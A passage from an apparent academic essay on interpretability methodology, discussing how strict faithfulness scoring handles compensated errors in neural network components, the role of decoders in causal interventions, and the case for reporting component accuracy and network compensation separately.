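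One objection is that strict matching lowers an explanation's score for omitting irrelevant differences, such as when a component's state differs from the explanation in a direction that doesn't affect any later part of the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often put networks into unusual states. These states are harmless for some claims and misleading for others, and the paper reports no principled method for telling which.

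Strict matching also depends on how a researcher decodes the states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested untrained language models with random weights. They looked for a simple algorithm for the task with Mary and John, and trained a flexible decoder to find the algorithm's variable in the models' states. Swaps then produced the predicted answer 100% of the time, even though the models couldn't do the task. A researcher using such a decoder could also miss the error on "lens".

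Both parts of the objection have partial answers. A researcher can test whether a difference is harmless by tracing its effects through the rest of the network. Liu and Chen rerun the network after an intervention, keeping every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the margin disappears. If no later component responds to the difference, the margin stays the same. The method worked well when individual neurons left their normal ranges, but less reliably when only the combination of their values was unusual. Measuring the distance from the altered state to the nearest ordinary one did worse than guessing on the task with "he" and "she".

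A researcher can fix the decoder in advance and test it on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible decoder had low accuracy. A decoder that reads +1 as "singular" only on "lens" would fail the same way, because its special rule doesn't apply to "bus". Subtracting 2 in Case B, however, works on every noun. Requiring the decoder to be linear also helps but isn't enough, since the search that linked women to plural verbs used a linear decoder. The researcher must also say which components the decoder reads, because in Case C a decoder that reads the detector and the flag together still finds no error.

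### How to count a compensated error

If the mismatch on "lens" survives these checks, strict explanatory faithfulness counts it against the explanation. This standard is simple and catches compensated errors, but it may treat a mistake in the network as a flaw in the explanation. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is still meant to measure temperature, and a manual that says so is correct. Likewise, if the detector is meant to track number, its +1 on "lens" is a failure of the detector.

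A more lenient rule would let researchers excuse the mismatch to keep the explanation simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation of maximum precision would contain a lot of noise, and that the right precision depends on what people want to do with the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this too, since a researcher can apply their measure d only to the inputs that matter. But compensated errors are easy to excuse, especially when they are rare. An average difference of 0.002 would fall within nearly any tolerance, so researchers would accept the explanation without learning that the detector fails on "lens".

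Researchers could instead report a component's accuracy and the network's compensation separately. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 of 1,000 nouns, but the network still classifies 18 of those 20 correctly and makes no other mistakes. The detector's accuracy is 98%, the network's is 99.8%, and the network compensates for 90% of the detector's errors. The detector's signal is therefore wrong ten times as often as the network's answers, which matters to anyone who wants to use the signal without the rest of the network. Researchers should also report what offsets the errors, if known, and whether correcting the detector reduces the loss, as in Cases A and D, or increases it, as in Case C.

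Even with separate figures, researchers need a standard of accuracy for the detector, and that standard depends on what the explanation claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make a similar point about explanations that list the parts of an input behind a decision, such as the reasons for refusing a loan. The list may mean that the decision depended on those reasons, or that they were enough to produce it. The two claims call for different scores, so they argue that researchers should decide which claim they are testing before choosing a score. "The detector tracks number" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the detector tracks number on every noun, or that it is supposed to.

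The role view supports the descriptive reading because it defines a component's function as what the component now contributes. On this reading, a mismatch that changes the result of an intervention is a flaw in the explanation, so the strict rule is appropriate. A better description, such as "the detector marks a final -s", may fix the flaw. Someone who prefers a simple causal model to an exact one can excuse a few exceptions, but should then call the explanation approximate.

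The selection view supports reporting separate figures, because a component can fail at the job training gave it while the network still answers correctly. The mismatch on "lens" counts against the detector if its job is to mark plurals, but against the explanation if its job is only to mark a final -s.

On the deployment view, a component can also fail while the network answers correctly, so separate figures suit this view too. The users' purpose then determines how much mismatch is tolerable, as with the editing program that needed confident answers.

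When researchers disagree about functions, it is safest to report separate figures. Readers can calculate the strict score or the output score from them, but can't recover the compensated errors from a single average.
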